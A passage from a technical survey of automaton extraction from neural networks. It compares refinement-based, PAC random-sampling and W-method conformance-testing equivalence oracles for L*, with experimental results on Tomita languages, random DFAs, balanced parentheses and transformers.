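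Of the two forms, random words work much better for `(10)*`. The wrong hypothesis correctly classifies the shortest accepted word, which is the empty word, and the shortest rejected words, 0 and 1. It misclassifies 10, 1010 and the three longer words of the language up to length ten. A single draw has about a 3 percent chance of producing one of these five words, so 100 draws have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one.

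### What the oracle guarantees

The oracle returns a word only after the network has classified it differently from the hypothesis, so every counterexample is real. A bad partition can waste time or cause the oracle to miss a mistake, but it cannot cause the learner to change a hypothesis that already agrees with the network.

Acceptance carries no such guarantee. Weiss and colleagues state that the hypothesis and the abstraction can match each other when neither matches the network, and they leave for future work a method that would provide a guarantee. The evidence for an acceptance is the set of words the oracle visits in its final pass. If the oracle reaches k regions and the alphabet has a symbols, it visits the empty word and a extensions of each region's representative, for a total of 1 + ka words. In the constructed case this is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. With 1,024 regions and an alphabet of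 three letters, it is at most 3,073.

When the oracle accepts an automaton, the automaton has therefore passed the equivalent of a test on a few thousand words at most. Unlike in an ordinary test, the oracle searches for words that lead the network into unexplored regions. If the hidden states in a region behave alike, the result of testing one applies to all of them.

Acceptance proves that the hypothesis is equivalent to the network if no two hidden states in the same region have a separating suffix in the network's language. Each representative can then stand in for every word that reaches its region, so the abstraction accepts exactly the network's language, and so does any hypothesis equivalent to the abstraction. The oracle cannot confirm this condition, because it detects a violation only when the words it visits cause a conflict.

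### Results on the Tomita languages

L* recovered the correct automaton from every GRU that Weiss and colleagues had trained on the seven Tomita languages, taking less than a second for each. The sample words helped a good deal. For the third, fourth and seventh languages, the first counterexample came from the random words rather than the partition. Random words alone also recovered all seven automata, but more slowly. The Tomita languages therefore show that the procedure works, but they are too easy to show that it needs the partition. Languages such as balanced parentheses provide stronger evidence for the partition, because random words seldom expose a mistake there.

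### Results on random automata

A larger experiment used 30 random minimal DFAs: ten with five states and three letters, ten with five states and five letters, and ten with ten states and three letters. Weiss and colleagues trained 180 networks, three LSTMs and three GRUs for each DFA, with two layers and 50, 100 or 500 hidden values. The training words had up to 100 symbols. Each extraction had a limit of 30 seconds. Most runs ended sooner with an accepted hypothesis, and for the others the last hypothesis counted as the result.

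They measured agreement on the training words and on 1,000 random words at each of the lengths 10, 50, 100 and 1,000. In every setting where the networks had perfect test accuracy, the automata agreed with them perfectly at all lengths, to the two decimals reported. L* needed between two and six counterexamples on average to reach this agreement, and none was longer than 20 symbols.

The number of states is more informative than the rounded agreement. For the ten-state languages, GRUs with 100 hidden values had a test accuracy of 1.0, but their automata averaged 23 states. None of those states is spurious, so some of these networks must deviate from the intended language in ways that the rounded accuracy does not show. For the largest GRUs on the five-letter languages, the average agreement was 1.0, but the automata averaged 4.9 states where the intended languages need five, so at least one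 automaton was too small.

In earlier experiments, from 2018, Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from 54 networks, using the coarse split and one accepted and one rejected sample word. In 36 cases the oracle accepted an automaton for exactly the intended language. In one case it clearly accepted too soon, settling on a two-state automaton for an LSTM with 100 hidden values trained on a five-state language. Average agreement for the three networks in that setting was between 91 and 94 percent, compared with close to 100 in most other settings. Weiss and colleagues suggest using a larger d when sampling shows that an accepted automaton is too simple.

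### The same networks without the safeguards

To find out how much the safeguards contribute, Weiss and colleagues set d = 1, removed the random words, and repeated the extraction from the 180 networks. Most runs ended in well under a second, because the oracle usually accepted the first hypothesis. The automata averaged about two states in 17 of the 18 settings, and agreement ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 across all 18.

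This result qualifies the claim that the partition refines itself as needed. Without the coarse split and the random words, the oracle rarely started refining the partition, for the reason the constructed case illustrates. The experiment removed both safeguards together, so it does not show which matters more. It also provides a baseline for the other results. A two-state automaton can reach an agreement of 0.75 on some of these languages, so 0.8 is a poor score and 0.99 is a good one.

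### Comparison with fixed partitions

Weiss and colleagues also tried two older methods on the 180 networks. They ran the interval method of Omlin and Giles with q = 2, the coarsest possible division, and a limit of 500 seconds. They also ran k-means on 5,000 hidden states with seven values of k from 1 to 31, and kept the automaton that agreed best with the network on its test words.

The table gives results for the ten-state languages, with each row averaged over ten networks. All figures except test accuracy and coverage measure agreement on random words of 100 symbols. The interval method often ran out of time and left transitions missing, so the last column gives its coverage, the share of these words that its automaton could read to the end.

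| Network | Test accuracy | Refined partition | Without safeguards | k-means | Intervals: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| LSTM, 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| LSTM, 500 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.0 |
| GRU, 50 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| GRU, 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| GRU, 500 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.0 |

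The interval automata for these languages had between 65,000 and 103,000 states on average. They were nearly always right on the words they could read to the end. Weiss and colleagues warn that this may mean little, because with 2⁵⁰ boxes or more, almost every hidden state may have had its own box, so that the automaton only records the words already explored. For the simplest languages, with five states and three letters, the automata did read every test word to the end on networks with 50 or 100 hidden values, but they still had 17,000 to 49,000 states on average.

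K-means did about as well as the refined partition on GRUs trained on five-state languages, but worse on the ten-state languages and on LSTMs. It also usually took longer, with average times of 22 to 290 seconds, compared with 3 to 31 for the refined partition.

Part of the gap may come from the limit on k. For GRUs with 100 hidden values and ten-state languages, the chosen k averaged 31, the maximum allowed, so the best automaton used the maximum number of clusters in all ten cases. Weiss and colleagues could not explain why k-means worked so much better on GRUs than on LSTMs.

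### Do hidden states group by automaton state?

Both k-means and the refined partition work best if hidden states that belong to the same automaton state lie close together. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens on 59 regular languages with automata of up to 12 states. They trained Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs, and kept the 1,350 networks that classified at least 80 percent of their test words correctly. They ran each network on 2,000 validation words, which gave about 10,000 hidden states, and labelled each one with the state that the minimal automaton reaches after reading the same prefix.

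They then tested whether flat boundaries can divide the hidden states according to these labels. Logistic regression, a standard method for finding such boundaries, separated them without error in 91 percent of the networks. Linear discriminant analysis, which makes stronger assumptions about the shape of the groups, did so in 74 percent. So in most networks, a partition can keep the automaton states apart, at least for the sampled words.

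Finding it without the labels is harder. If n is the number of states in the minimal automaton, k-means found clusters that never mix two automaton states in this many of the 1,350 networks:

| Number of clusters | Networks with no mixed cluster |
|---|---|
| n | 49 |
| 2n | 209 |
| 4n | 432 |
| 6n | 629 |
| 8n | 783 |

One cluster per automaton state is almost never enough, and even with eight times as many clusters, k-means succeeded in only 58 percent of the networks. The networks seem to use several groups of hidden states for a single automaton state. The Elman networks that Muškardin and colleagues built by hand to imitate a given DFA do this too. Their hidden state records the last transition, so there is a separate cluster for every combination of state and symbol.

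Redundant groups do not harm the refinement oracle, because it allows many regions to share one hypothesis state. The oracle also uses better information than k-means, which uses only the distances between hidden states. The oracle has no labels, but each split by support vector machine starts from hidden states that the network's classifications have shown to be different.

The results also help explain the difference between GRUs and LSTMs. Muškardin and colleagues found that GRUs formed the clearest groups of all the architectures they tested, which is consistent with Weiss and colleagues' experiments, where k-means worked well on GRUs. The reason GRUs form clearer groups is still unknown.

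Using more clusters is not enough by itself. Another clustering method, mean shift, avoided mixed clusters in 1,331 networks, but in some of them it divided about 2,500 hidden states into more than 1,400 clusters. Muškardin and colleagues point out that this hardly groups the hidden states at all. The interval method has the same weakness, since nearly every hidden state can have its own box.

The failures are hard to interpret because the labels come from the intended language. If a network classifies only 80 percent of its test words correctly, its own language has different Myhill-Nerode classes, and a cluster that mixes two intended states may accurately reflect the network's error. In the training runs that Muškardin and colleagues followed, clusters became less mixed as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. In 90 of the 95 networks they examined with perfect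 accuracy, k-means with 8n clusters avoided all mixing. However, these networks began training from slightly disturbed versions of the hand-built weights, which favour tight clusters from the outset.

Muškardin and colleagues measure mixing within clusters on a scale from 0, where every cluster contains hidden states of only one automaton state, to 1, where all the automaton states are equally common in every cluster. With 8n clusters the mean was 0.018, but the worst network scored 0.67. They conclude that the grouping of hidden states is not reliable enough on its own for safety-critical uses. For the oracle, the exceptions matter more than the average, because a region that mixes automaton states can lead it to accept a wrong automaton.

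### A passive learner on the Tomita languages

Some recent methods rely on this grouping and ask no queries. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) learns an automaton from a fixed set of recorded runs of the network. The algorithm first arranges the runs in a tree with a state for each prefix, and stores with each state a box that encloses the hidden states observed there. It then merges states that have the same verdict and similar hidden states, meaning that the angle between the centres of their boxes is small enough. The method is mainly intended for alphabets with infinitely many symbols, such as the real numbers, which L* in its usual form cannot handle.

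For networks trained on the seven Tomita languages, the automata that Slimi and colleagues extracted agreed with each network on all test words. These results replace those of an earlier workshop version, after Slimi and colleagues found errors in their code. The automata have between one and four states, which matches the minimal DFAs if the dead state is not counted. The passive learner thus does as well on these languages as L* with the refined partition, although Slimi and colleagues compared it with another state-merging method and not with L*.

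Equal scores on such easy languages are weak evidence of how the two approaches would compare on harder ones. The similarity threshold has to be chosen in advance, like q and K in the older methods. If the passive learner wrongly merges two states, it has no equivalence query to reveal the mistake.

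## Equivalence queries by random sampling

Weiss and colleagues used random words only as a safeguard for the refinement oracle, but an oracle can also rely on them entirely. Such an oracle accepts a hypothesis if it agrees with the network on every word in a random sample. It needs only the network's classifications, and the sample size limits the likely error of an accepted hypothesis.

Angluin suggested random sampling in the 1987 paper that introduced L*, for teachers that cannot compare two languages exactly. She used Leslie Valiant's framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a learner may be slightly wrong ("approximately") and may occasionally fail ("probably"), as long as the error and the probability of failure stay below limits chosen in advance.

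### How many words to draw

Let D be a probability distribution over words. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that a word drawn from D is a counterexample. The user chooses ε, the largest tolerable error, and δ, the largest tolerable probability that the procedure accepts a hypothesis whose error exceeds ε.

Suppose the error of the current hypothesis exceeds ε. A random word then fails to reveal the error with probability less than 1 − ε, and m independent words all fail with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).

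This would settle the sample size if there were only one equivalence query. But L* may ask many, and each one is another opportunity to accept a bad hypothesis. The oracle therefore allows a failure probability of δ/2 at the first query, δ/4 at the second and δ/2ⁱ at the i-th. However many queries there are, these add up to no more than δ. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ/2ⁱ and solving for m gives the sample size for the i-th query, rounded up to a whole number:

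mᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the oracle draws 369 words at the first query and 993 at the tenth. Ten full samples total about 6,800 words, which is little computation for a network. Dividing δ by 1,000 adds only 691 words to each sample, while dividing ε by 1,000 makes each sample 1,000 times larger.

Each equivalence query needs a new random sample of words. The calculation assumes that the hypothesis does not depend on the words used to test it, but L* has already changed its hypothesis to fit counterexamples from earlier samples.

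### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draws, the procedure never accepts a hypothesis whose error under D is greater than ε. With δ = 0.05, at most one run in twenty ends by accepting an automaton with error above ε. This guarantee holds for any network and any distribution D, provided that the test words are drawn from the same D that defines the error. It does not limit the error on words that are rare under D.

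The first hypothesis for `(10)*` accepts only the empty word, but it can still be approximately correct, depending on D. Suppose D picks a length between 0 and 100, each equally likely, and then picks every symbol at random. The hypothesis wrongly rejects 10, 1010 and 48 longer words of up to 100 symbols, but the probability of drawing one of them is only about 0.33 percent, so the hypothesis is approximately correct for ε = 0.01. A first query with 369 words accepts it about 30 percent of the time. If D picks lengths between 0 and 10 instead, the error is 3 percent, and the same test accepts the hypothesis less than once in 80,000 runs.

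No choice of D avoids this problem entirely. For any D, there is a length beyond which all words together have probability below ε, so an automaton can misclassify every longer word and still satisfy the guarantee.

Weiss and colleagues drew 100 random words before accepting a hypothesis, which amounts to a small PAC test. Solving the formula for ε with m = 100 and δ = 0.05 gives an error of at most 3.7 percent if the first test accepts, and 5.8 percent if the fourth does. The words had at most ten symbols, so the bound does not cover longer words.

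### Bounded-L*

*Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) uses random sampling to learn automata from networks and analyses the result in PAC terms. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019), a master's thesis supervised by Yovine, extends that paper and describes the algorithm, Bounded-L*, in detail.

The membership queries go to the network and the equivalence queries to the PAC test. Since L* may never pass the test if the network's language is not regular, Bounded-L* has two limits, one on the number of states and one on the length of the words in membership queries. It stops in any of three cases:

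- The hypothesis passes the PAC test.
- The hypothesis fails the test and has more states than the limit allows.
- Completing the observation table would require a membership query longer than the limit.

The usual guarantee applies in the first case. In the other two, the algorithm returns its last hypothesis, which failed its most recent test. Since the algorithm tests a hypothesis before checking its number of states, the returned automaton can be somewhat larger than the limit.

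### What can be claimed after a limit is reached

A failed test still contains information. If the network and the hypothesis disagree on only one word out of 200, the hypothesis is probably a good approximation. Mayr turns this into a bound. Suppose that the last test used r words, that k of them were counterexamples, and that the true error is greater than ε. If at most k words are counterexamples, then some group of r − k words contains none. For any particular group, the probability of this is less than e^(−ε(r−k)), and the number of possible groups is the binomial coefficient C(r, k). The probability of seeing so few counterexamples is therefore below

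δ* = C(r, k) · e^(−ε(r−k)).

One can keep ε and use δ* as the new failure probability, or keep δ and solve for the error that the test still supports:

ε* = (ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k).

With ε = δ = 0.05, the tenth query uses 199 words. The formulas then give the following values:

| Counterexamples among 199 words | Share of the sample | ε* with δ = 0.05 | δ* with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
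| 1 | 0.5% | 4.2% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 6.5% | above 1 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 12.7% | above 1 |

The original requirement is still met after one counterexample, but after two, δ* is above 1 and therefore uninformative, so only the weaker claim about ε* remains. The bound is also loose. For five counterexamples among 199 words, the exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 5.2 percent, less than half of ε*. Both figures apply only to the last test, because the formula uses δ rather than δ/2ⁱ, the smaller share that the i-th query would have in a whole run.

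Mayr also considers a test that tolerates k counterexamples from the start and draws a larger sample to compensate. This test would keep the original ε and δ, but it would not ensure that the learning ends, and the sample size is computationally demanding to calculate. Relaxing ε and δ does not ensure that the learning ends either, because there may be no small automaton close enough to the network to meet even the relaxed values.

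### Experiments with Bounded-L*

Mayr trained LSTMs on words from known automata and ran Bounded-L* on them, with ε = δ = 0.05 in all but the first experiment. The table's second column shows each network's error rate on the language it was trained to recognize.

| Intended language | Network's error | Limits | Different automata | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| words that end in a, and the empty word | none found | not reached | 1 | 2 |
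| a DFA from the literature | 43.0% | 10 states | 6 | 11–13 |
| the same DFA, other training data | 33.5% | query length 12 | 11 | 4–27 |
| alternating bit protocol | 24.7% | query length 5 | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| sessions in an online shop | 0.006% | 10 states, query length 16 | 6 | 3–13 |

In the first experiment, all 100 runs recovered the intended automaton across various values of ε and δ. Mayr remarks that this rarely happens in practice because few networks fit their task perfectly. The other experiments therefore use imperfect networks.

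The network in the second row misclassified 43 percent of its test words, yet automata with 11 to 13 states disagreed with it on fewer than 5 percent. All 20 runs still reached the state limit without passing the PAC test. The test rejects a hypothesis after a single counterexample, so a hypothesis with an error of 2 percent, well within the 5 percent tolerance, passes a sample of 199 words less than 2 percent of the time. The PAC guarantee is only that the test seldom accepts a hypothesis whose error exceeds the tolerance. A hypothesis within the tolerance can be rejected repeatedly, and L* then keeps adding states to correct rare disagreements.

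In the third row, all 20 runs reached the limit on query length. The automata disagreed with the network on more than 5 percent of the words, but the error never exceeded ε*. Mayr takes this as support for the analysis, though it is a mild test because ε* is so loose.

A more serious concern is that Bounded-L* learned 11 different automata, with between 4 and 27 states, from the same network. Mayr suggests three causes: the network's language may not be regular, the samples are random, and the choice of counterexample affects what L* learns next. The guarantee allows this variation, because two automata that each disagree with the network on 5 percent of the words can disagree with each other on up to 10 percent and differ greatly in size.

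Random sampling can miss a network's rare mistakes, as the online shop example shows. The network had misclassified one of its 16,000 test words. Mayr found that it accepted a session in which a customer puts a product in the cart, empties the cart and then buys, which the shop's rules forbid. Most of the learned automata correctly rejected this session and therefore did not match the network, so a reader of those automata would not have discovered the network's error.

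### Checking a property while learning

*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) describes a way to check whether a network accepts any word that a property forbids, without first building an automaton for the network. L* instead learns the set of words that the network accepts and the property forbids. A membership query runs the network on a word and checks the word against the property.

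If the network never breaks the rule, this target is empty. The first hypothesis of L*, which rejects every word, is then correct, and one PAC test is enough to accept it. Learning can therefore end quickly even if the network's full language is not regular. When the test accepts the empty language, we have confidence 1 − δ that a word drawn from D is both forbidden and accepted by the network with probability at most ε.

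Learning an automaton for the whole network first would give the same numerical bound. If that automaton satisfies the property and its error is at most ε, any forbidden word that the network accepts is a disagreement between the two, so the probability of drawing one is at most ε. But if the automaton accepts a forbidden word, that may be the automaton's mistake, so someone has to run the network on that word to check. When L* learns the violations directly, every accepting state comes from a word in the table that the network accepts and the property forbids, so a nonempty result proves that the network violates the property. Mayr, Yovine and Visca, in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the learned automaton as a readable description of the network's violations.

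This removes false alarms but does not make rare violations easier to find. If sessions in which a customer buys from an empty cart are rare under D, the test can still accept the empty language.

### Refinement and sampling on balanced parentheses

The main objection to random sampling is that it can be slow to find rare counterexamples. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), an early version of the work by Weiss and colleagues, warned that sampling may take a long time when the network and the hypothesis are similar. If they differ on a share p of the words, the oracle needs 1/p draws on average to find a difference, and each correction to the hypothesis usually lowers p.

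Weiss and colleagues later compared the refinement oracle with random sampling on balanced parentheses. The 28-symbol alphabet consisted of the two parentheses and the letters a to z, and the letters could appear anywhere in a word. They trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 hidden values, until both classified all their training words correctly. They then ran L* on each network twice, for 400 seconds with each method. The random sampler drew up to 1,000 uniformly random words of length 1, then up to 1,000 of length 2, and so on until it found a counterexample.

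L* can only approximate the language of balanced parentheses with automata that handle nesting up to some depth. The words (()) and ((())) have depths 2 and 3. The table shows the greatest depth to which any hypothesis matched the language, and how well the final automaton agreed with the network on the network's training words.

| Network | Depth, refinement | Depth, sampling | Agreement, refinement | Agreement, sampling |
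|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 8 | 2 | 99.98% | 87.12% |
| LSTM | 8 | 3 | 99.98% | 94.19% |

The refinement oracle found ten counterexamples for the GRU and nine for the LSTM, searching for about 50 seconds per network. After the word )), most were simple nested parentheses such as (()) and ((())), each one level deeper than the last. The sampler found only two counterexamples for the GRU and three for the LSTM. The last of these, ((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew, took 231.5 seconds. The refinement oracle also found an unbalanced word that the GRU accepted, which the sampler did not find.

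Most of the gap arises because uniform sampling rarely produces balanced words with nested parentheses. Only one of the 28⁴ = 614,656 words of length 4 is (()). Such words are more common at length 10, because letters can be placed among the parentheses in many ways, but only about one uniform word in 4,600 is balanced with a depth of 2 or more, and about one in three million is balanced with a depth of 3 or more.

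A PAC test with this distribution would have done no better. Suppose a hypothesis is correct up to depth 1 and the network handles deeper words correctly. On uniform words of length 10, the hypothesis has an error of about 0.02 percent, far below ε = 0.01, and a sample of 369 words contains a counterexample only about 8 percent of the time. The guarantee holds, but nearly all the words it covers are unbalanced, and both the network and the hypothesis reject them.

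### Choosing the distribution

The experiment therefore shows that uniform sampling is weak, but not how sampling from a better distribution would compare. Weiss and colleagues measured agreement on the training words, about 60 percent of which were balanced, with depths of up to 11. The sampler's automaton for the GRU was wrong on 12.88 percent of these words. A sampler drawing from the same source would have needed about eight words, on average, to find the next counterexample.

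Drawing from that source requires knowledge that the user may not have. Weiss and colleagues wrote a program to generate balanced words and altered some of them at random to obtain negative examples. Mayr points out that the training data may not be available, in which case querying the network is the only option. A test that stays close to the training words also rarely reaches the unusual inputs on which a well-trained network is most likely to go wrong. A language model can supply the words itself, although the counterexamples found this way can be very long.

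Uniform sampling works well where counterexamples are common. It succeeded on the Tomita languages with up to 1,000 words per query, taking about ten seconds for each language, and it also recovered many of the random automata that Weiss and colleagues used. On their network for email addresses, which has an alphabet of 38 symbols, it found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one they had supplied at the start. The size of the alphabet and the rarity of accepted words thus indicate the difficulty better than the number of states does.

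If the hidden states are available, a user can combine the two oracles by using refinement to find counterexamples and a PAC test before accepting the final automaton.

### Transformers and the refinement oracle

At each position, a transformer uses attention to draw directly on all earlier positions instead of updating a hidden state from symbol to symbol. Random sampling applies to transformers without change because it uses only the network's outputs. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, nevertheless chose the refinement oracle of Weiss and colleagues. They partitioned the activations from which the transformer computes its output in one final step, rather than hidden states. Their learner produces Moore machines, which are like DFAs but can give a state any label, not only accept or reject.

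The experiment used small one-layer transformers, three for each of seven regular languages, trained on words of length 32. Each extraction was stopped after 30 seconds. The oracle accepted the intended machine in all three runs for five of the languages, and in two of the three runs for the other two.

One of those two languages was Parity, the binary words with an odd number of 1s. The transformers had learned its rule only for short words. In the last ten positions of words of length 100, their predictions were correct only 46 percent of the time on average. Yet in two runs the oracle accepted the machine for Parity in less than a quarter of a second, because it explored short words first, found no conflict and stopped. A few random words of length 100 would very probably have exposed the difference, so a sampler with a suitable D would have been the better oracle on this task.

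The partition is also less justified for a transformer than for a recurrent network. If two words leave a recurrent network in the same hidden state, the network must treat all their continuations alike. If two words produce the same final activations in a transformer, it classifies them the same way, but it can still classify their continuations differently because attention also uses the earlier symbols. Adriaensen and Maene argue that a transformer must simulate the automaton's states if it recognises a regular language. They consider it unnecessary to train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extract an automaton from that network, as Zhang and colleagues did in the same year. Their results support this position for transformers that have learned the language. The argument does not cover transformers that fail on long words, such as those trained on Parity.

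### Sampling trees for nested languages

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, apply the PAC test to languages that no DFA can describe. They learn visibly pushdown languages, in which some symbols open a nested block and others close it, as parentheses do. An earlier method by Barbot and colleagues learned grammars for such languages from recurrent networks, but its equivalence oracle searched the network's internal state. Da Silva and Yovine replace that search with random sampling, so the method also works for transformers.

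The learner works with trees, and every balanced word has exactly one. An opening parenthesis becomes a node with two branches. The left branch holds the contents of the parentheses, and the right branch holds the rest of the word, starting with the matching closing parenthesis. For the i-th query, the oracle draws random trees, using the formula above to set the sample size. The guarantee then limits the share of random trees, rather than random words, on which the learned automaton is wrong.

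Many trees do not follow this pattern. For example, if the right branch of an opening parenthesis is empty, the tree may read as the unbalanced word ((). The earlier method counts all such trees as rejected without running the network. Da Silva and Yovine add a version that runs the network on a tree's word whenever the word is unbalanced. They sample trees rather than words because several trees can give the same unbalanced word and there is no rule for choosing among them.

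The two versions gave very different pictures of a transformer trained on balanced parentheses, with ε = δ = 0.05:

| | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Membership queries | 136 | 13,594 |
| Unbalanced words tried | 78 | 12,001 |
| Of these, accepted by the transformer | 33 | 9,535 |
| States of the learned tree automaton | 2 | 53 |

The counts for the earlier rule come from an added check that runs the transformer on unbalanced words without showing the learner the answers. Under that rule, the learner obtained exactly the grammar of balanced parentheses and passed the PAC test, while the transformer accepted 33 of the 78 unbalanced words tested. The guarantee was valid, but it covered the automaton's agreement with a teacher that automatically rejected every unbalanced word. On 15 languages that were visibly pushdown, by contrast, the target accepted none of the 24,228 unbalanced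 words tested.

The share of 9,535 out of 12,001 does not estimate how often the transformer accepts unbalanced words in general because, as da Silva and Yovine note, these words come from the learner's own queries and so depend on its earlier counterexamples. Each accepted unbalanced word still proves that the transformer's language differs from the intended one. Bounding how common such words are would require a separate sample from a fixed distribution.

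## Equivalence queries by conformance testing

A PAC test draws words from the same distribution whatever the hypothesis, but the oracle has access to every state and transition of the hypothesis and can use them to choose better test words. Software engineers do this in conformance testing. They have an automaton as a specification and an implementation they can run but not inspect. They look for a finite set of inputs, called a test suite, that would expose any difference between the two. In an equivalence query, the hypothesis is the specification and the network is the implementation.

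No finite test suite can prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to the implementation for every possible implementation. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, points out that a system can agree with the hypothesis on all words of length n and still differ on a word of length n + 1. A finite suite is enough if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states in the implementation.

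### The W-method

The standard solution is the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow published separately in the 1970s. The tester first chooses k, the number of states that the implementation may have beyond those of the hypothesis. Every test word then has three parts:

- a word from the transition cover, which contains one word leading to each state of the hypothesis, and all extensions of these words by one symbol;
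- any word of at most k symbols, including the empty word;
- a suffix from a set W, which contains the empty word and a separating suffix for every pair of states.

The suite consists of all the combinations. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, call such a suite k-complete because it distinguishes the hypothesis from every inequivalent automaton with at most k more states.

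The first hypothesis for `(10)*` has two states, Start and Reject, and accepts only the empty word. The empty word leads to Start, 0 leads to Reject, and the empty suffix separates the two states. With k = 0, the test suite is the transition cover: the empty word, 0, 1, 00 and 01. A network that has learned `(10)*` classifies all five words as the hypothesis does, so the wrong automaton passes. With k = 1, the suite grows to eleven words, including 10, which the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects.

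A test suite built from the prefixes and suffixes of the observation table gives L* new information only when k is at least 1. With k = 0, the learner has already queried every word in the suite, and the hypothesis matches all the answers.

### Why passing proves equivalence

Suppose that the hypothesis has n states, that the minimal DFA for the network's language has at most n + k states, and that the network agrees with the hypothesis on the whole test suite. Let C contain one word leading to each state of the hypothesis, with the empty word for the initial state. The proof has three steps.

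1. The words in C lead to n different states of the network's DFA. For any two of them, W contains a suffix that separates them in the hypothesis, and the network gave the same verdicts, so the suffix separates them in the network's language too.
2. At most k states of the network's DFA remain. If any remain, extending the words in C by one symbol reaches at least one of them, and the same holds for each further symbol. The words in C followed by up to k symbols therefore reach every state, and one more symbol covers every transition.
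3. Suppose that two of these words lead to the same state of the network's DFA. The network then gives them the same verdict after every suffix. The hypothesis gives the same verdicts after the suffixes in W, which separate all its states, so the two words also lead to the same state of the hypothesis.

Every state of the network's DFA thus has exactly one counterpart in the hypothesis, and transitions on the same symbol take a state and its counterpart to another such pair. The two automata therefore stay in matching states as they read the same word. Matching states either both accept or both reject because W contains the empty suffix, so the automata accept the same language.

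Only step 2 uses the limit on the number of states, and it needs only that every state of the network's DFA can be reached by a word in C followed by at most k symbols. This can hold for a DFA with far more than n + k states. A suite's fault domain is the class of automata for which it is complete. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to nondeterministic and weighted automata, and they deliberately avoid fixing this class in advance as all automata of a certain size. The tester still has to assume that the network's DFA is in the fault domain, but a broader domain makes that assumption weaker.

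### The cost of a complete suite

For a hypothesis with five states, four suffixes are always enough, since each suffix can be chosen to split a group of states that the others do not separate. With k = 3, the size of the suite depends heavily on the alphabet:

| | 2 symbols | 28 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the transition cover | 11 | 141 |
| Words of at most three symbols | 15 | 22,765 |
| Separating suffixes | 4 | 4 |
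| Test words, at most | 660 | 12,839,460 |

The larger alphabet comes from the balanced-parentheses language used by Weiss and colleagues. For this alphabet, raising k from 3 to 4 would increase the limit to about 360 million words.

Every complete test suite grows exponentially with k. If the hypothesis rejects every word, an automaton that accepts only one word, of length k − 1, has k more states than the hypothesis. Any word of that length could be the accepted one, so a complete suite must contain them all. With two symbols, that is at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ tests.

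*CALF* (van Heerdt, Sammartino and Silva, 2017) describes how a learner that knows an upper bound n on the number of states can do without equivalence queries. The learner fills a table that uses all words of up to n − 1 symbols as both prefixes and suffixes, and builds the correct automaton from it. The table's size is again exponential, now in n.

### Cheaper variants

The Wp-method keeps the guarantee but uses fewer suffixes. It applies the whole set W only to words that begin with a member of C and continue with at most k symbols. These tests establish that every state of the implementation behaves like some state of the hypothesis on the suffixes in W. For the remaining words in the transition cover, the tester only needs to check that the implementation reaches the expected state, using the suffixes that separate that state from the others. If two suffixes suffice for each state, the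 660 tests in the example fall to 480, and the 12.8 million fall to about 6.6 million. The number of tests still grows exponentially because the number of middle words stays the same.

Other variants lack the guarantee. In the random-W method, as Muškardin describes it, each test consists of a word leading to a state of the hypothesis, a random sequence of symbols, and a random suffix from W. The method generates a fixed number of tests for each state. With 100 tests per state, a five-state hypothesis requires 500 tests, whatever the size of the alphabet.

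Tests can also target transitions. One method generates many random words and keeps a subset that covers as many combinations of transitions as possible. Another, the transition-focus oracle, builds a word symbol by symbol. At each step, it stays in the hypothesis's current state with a set probability, such as 0.2, and otherwise moves to a different state. This suits balanced parentheses, where words can also contain letters but only the parentheses change the state.

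Muškardin and his coauthors implemented these methods in AALpy, a Python library for learning automata. To learn from a network, the user supplies one function that resets the hidden state and another that feeds in a symbol and returns the output. The user then chooses a learner, such as L*, and an equivalence oracle. The library can also learn from recorded data without queries, and *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) presents a general state-merging approach for this.

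### The state limit for a trained network

For a network, nobody knows a useful value of k. It can't be chosen from the number of states that the intended language needs because, as Muškardin points out for software in general, bugs in an implementation can add states that the specification doesn't have. One GRU that Weiss and colleagues trained on a ten-state language needed at least 155 states. Finite precision limits the number of hidden states, but the limit is far too large for any test suite.

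Without knowing k, a tester can still draw an either-or conclusion. If a five-state hypothesis passes the complete suite for k = 3, then either it is exactly right or the network's language needs at least nine states. The PAC test supports a different kind of conclusion:

| | W-method | PAC test |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The network's minimal DFA has at most k more states than the hypothesis | The test words are independent draws from a distribution D |
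| Can the tester make sure that it holds? | No | Yes |
| Conclusion after a pass | The hypothesis is right on every word | The error under D is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ |
| Number of tests | Exponential in k | Roughly proportional to 1/ε |
| Main weakness | k may be too small | Words that are rare under D may still be wrong |

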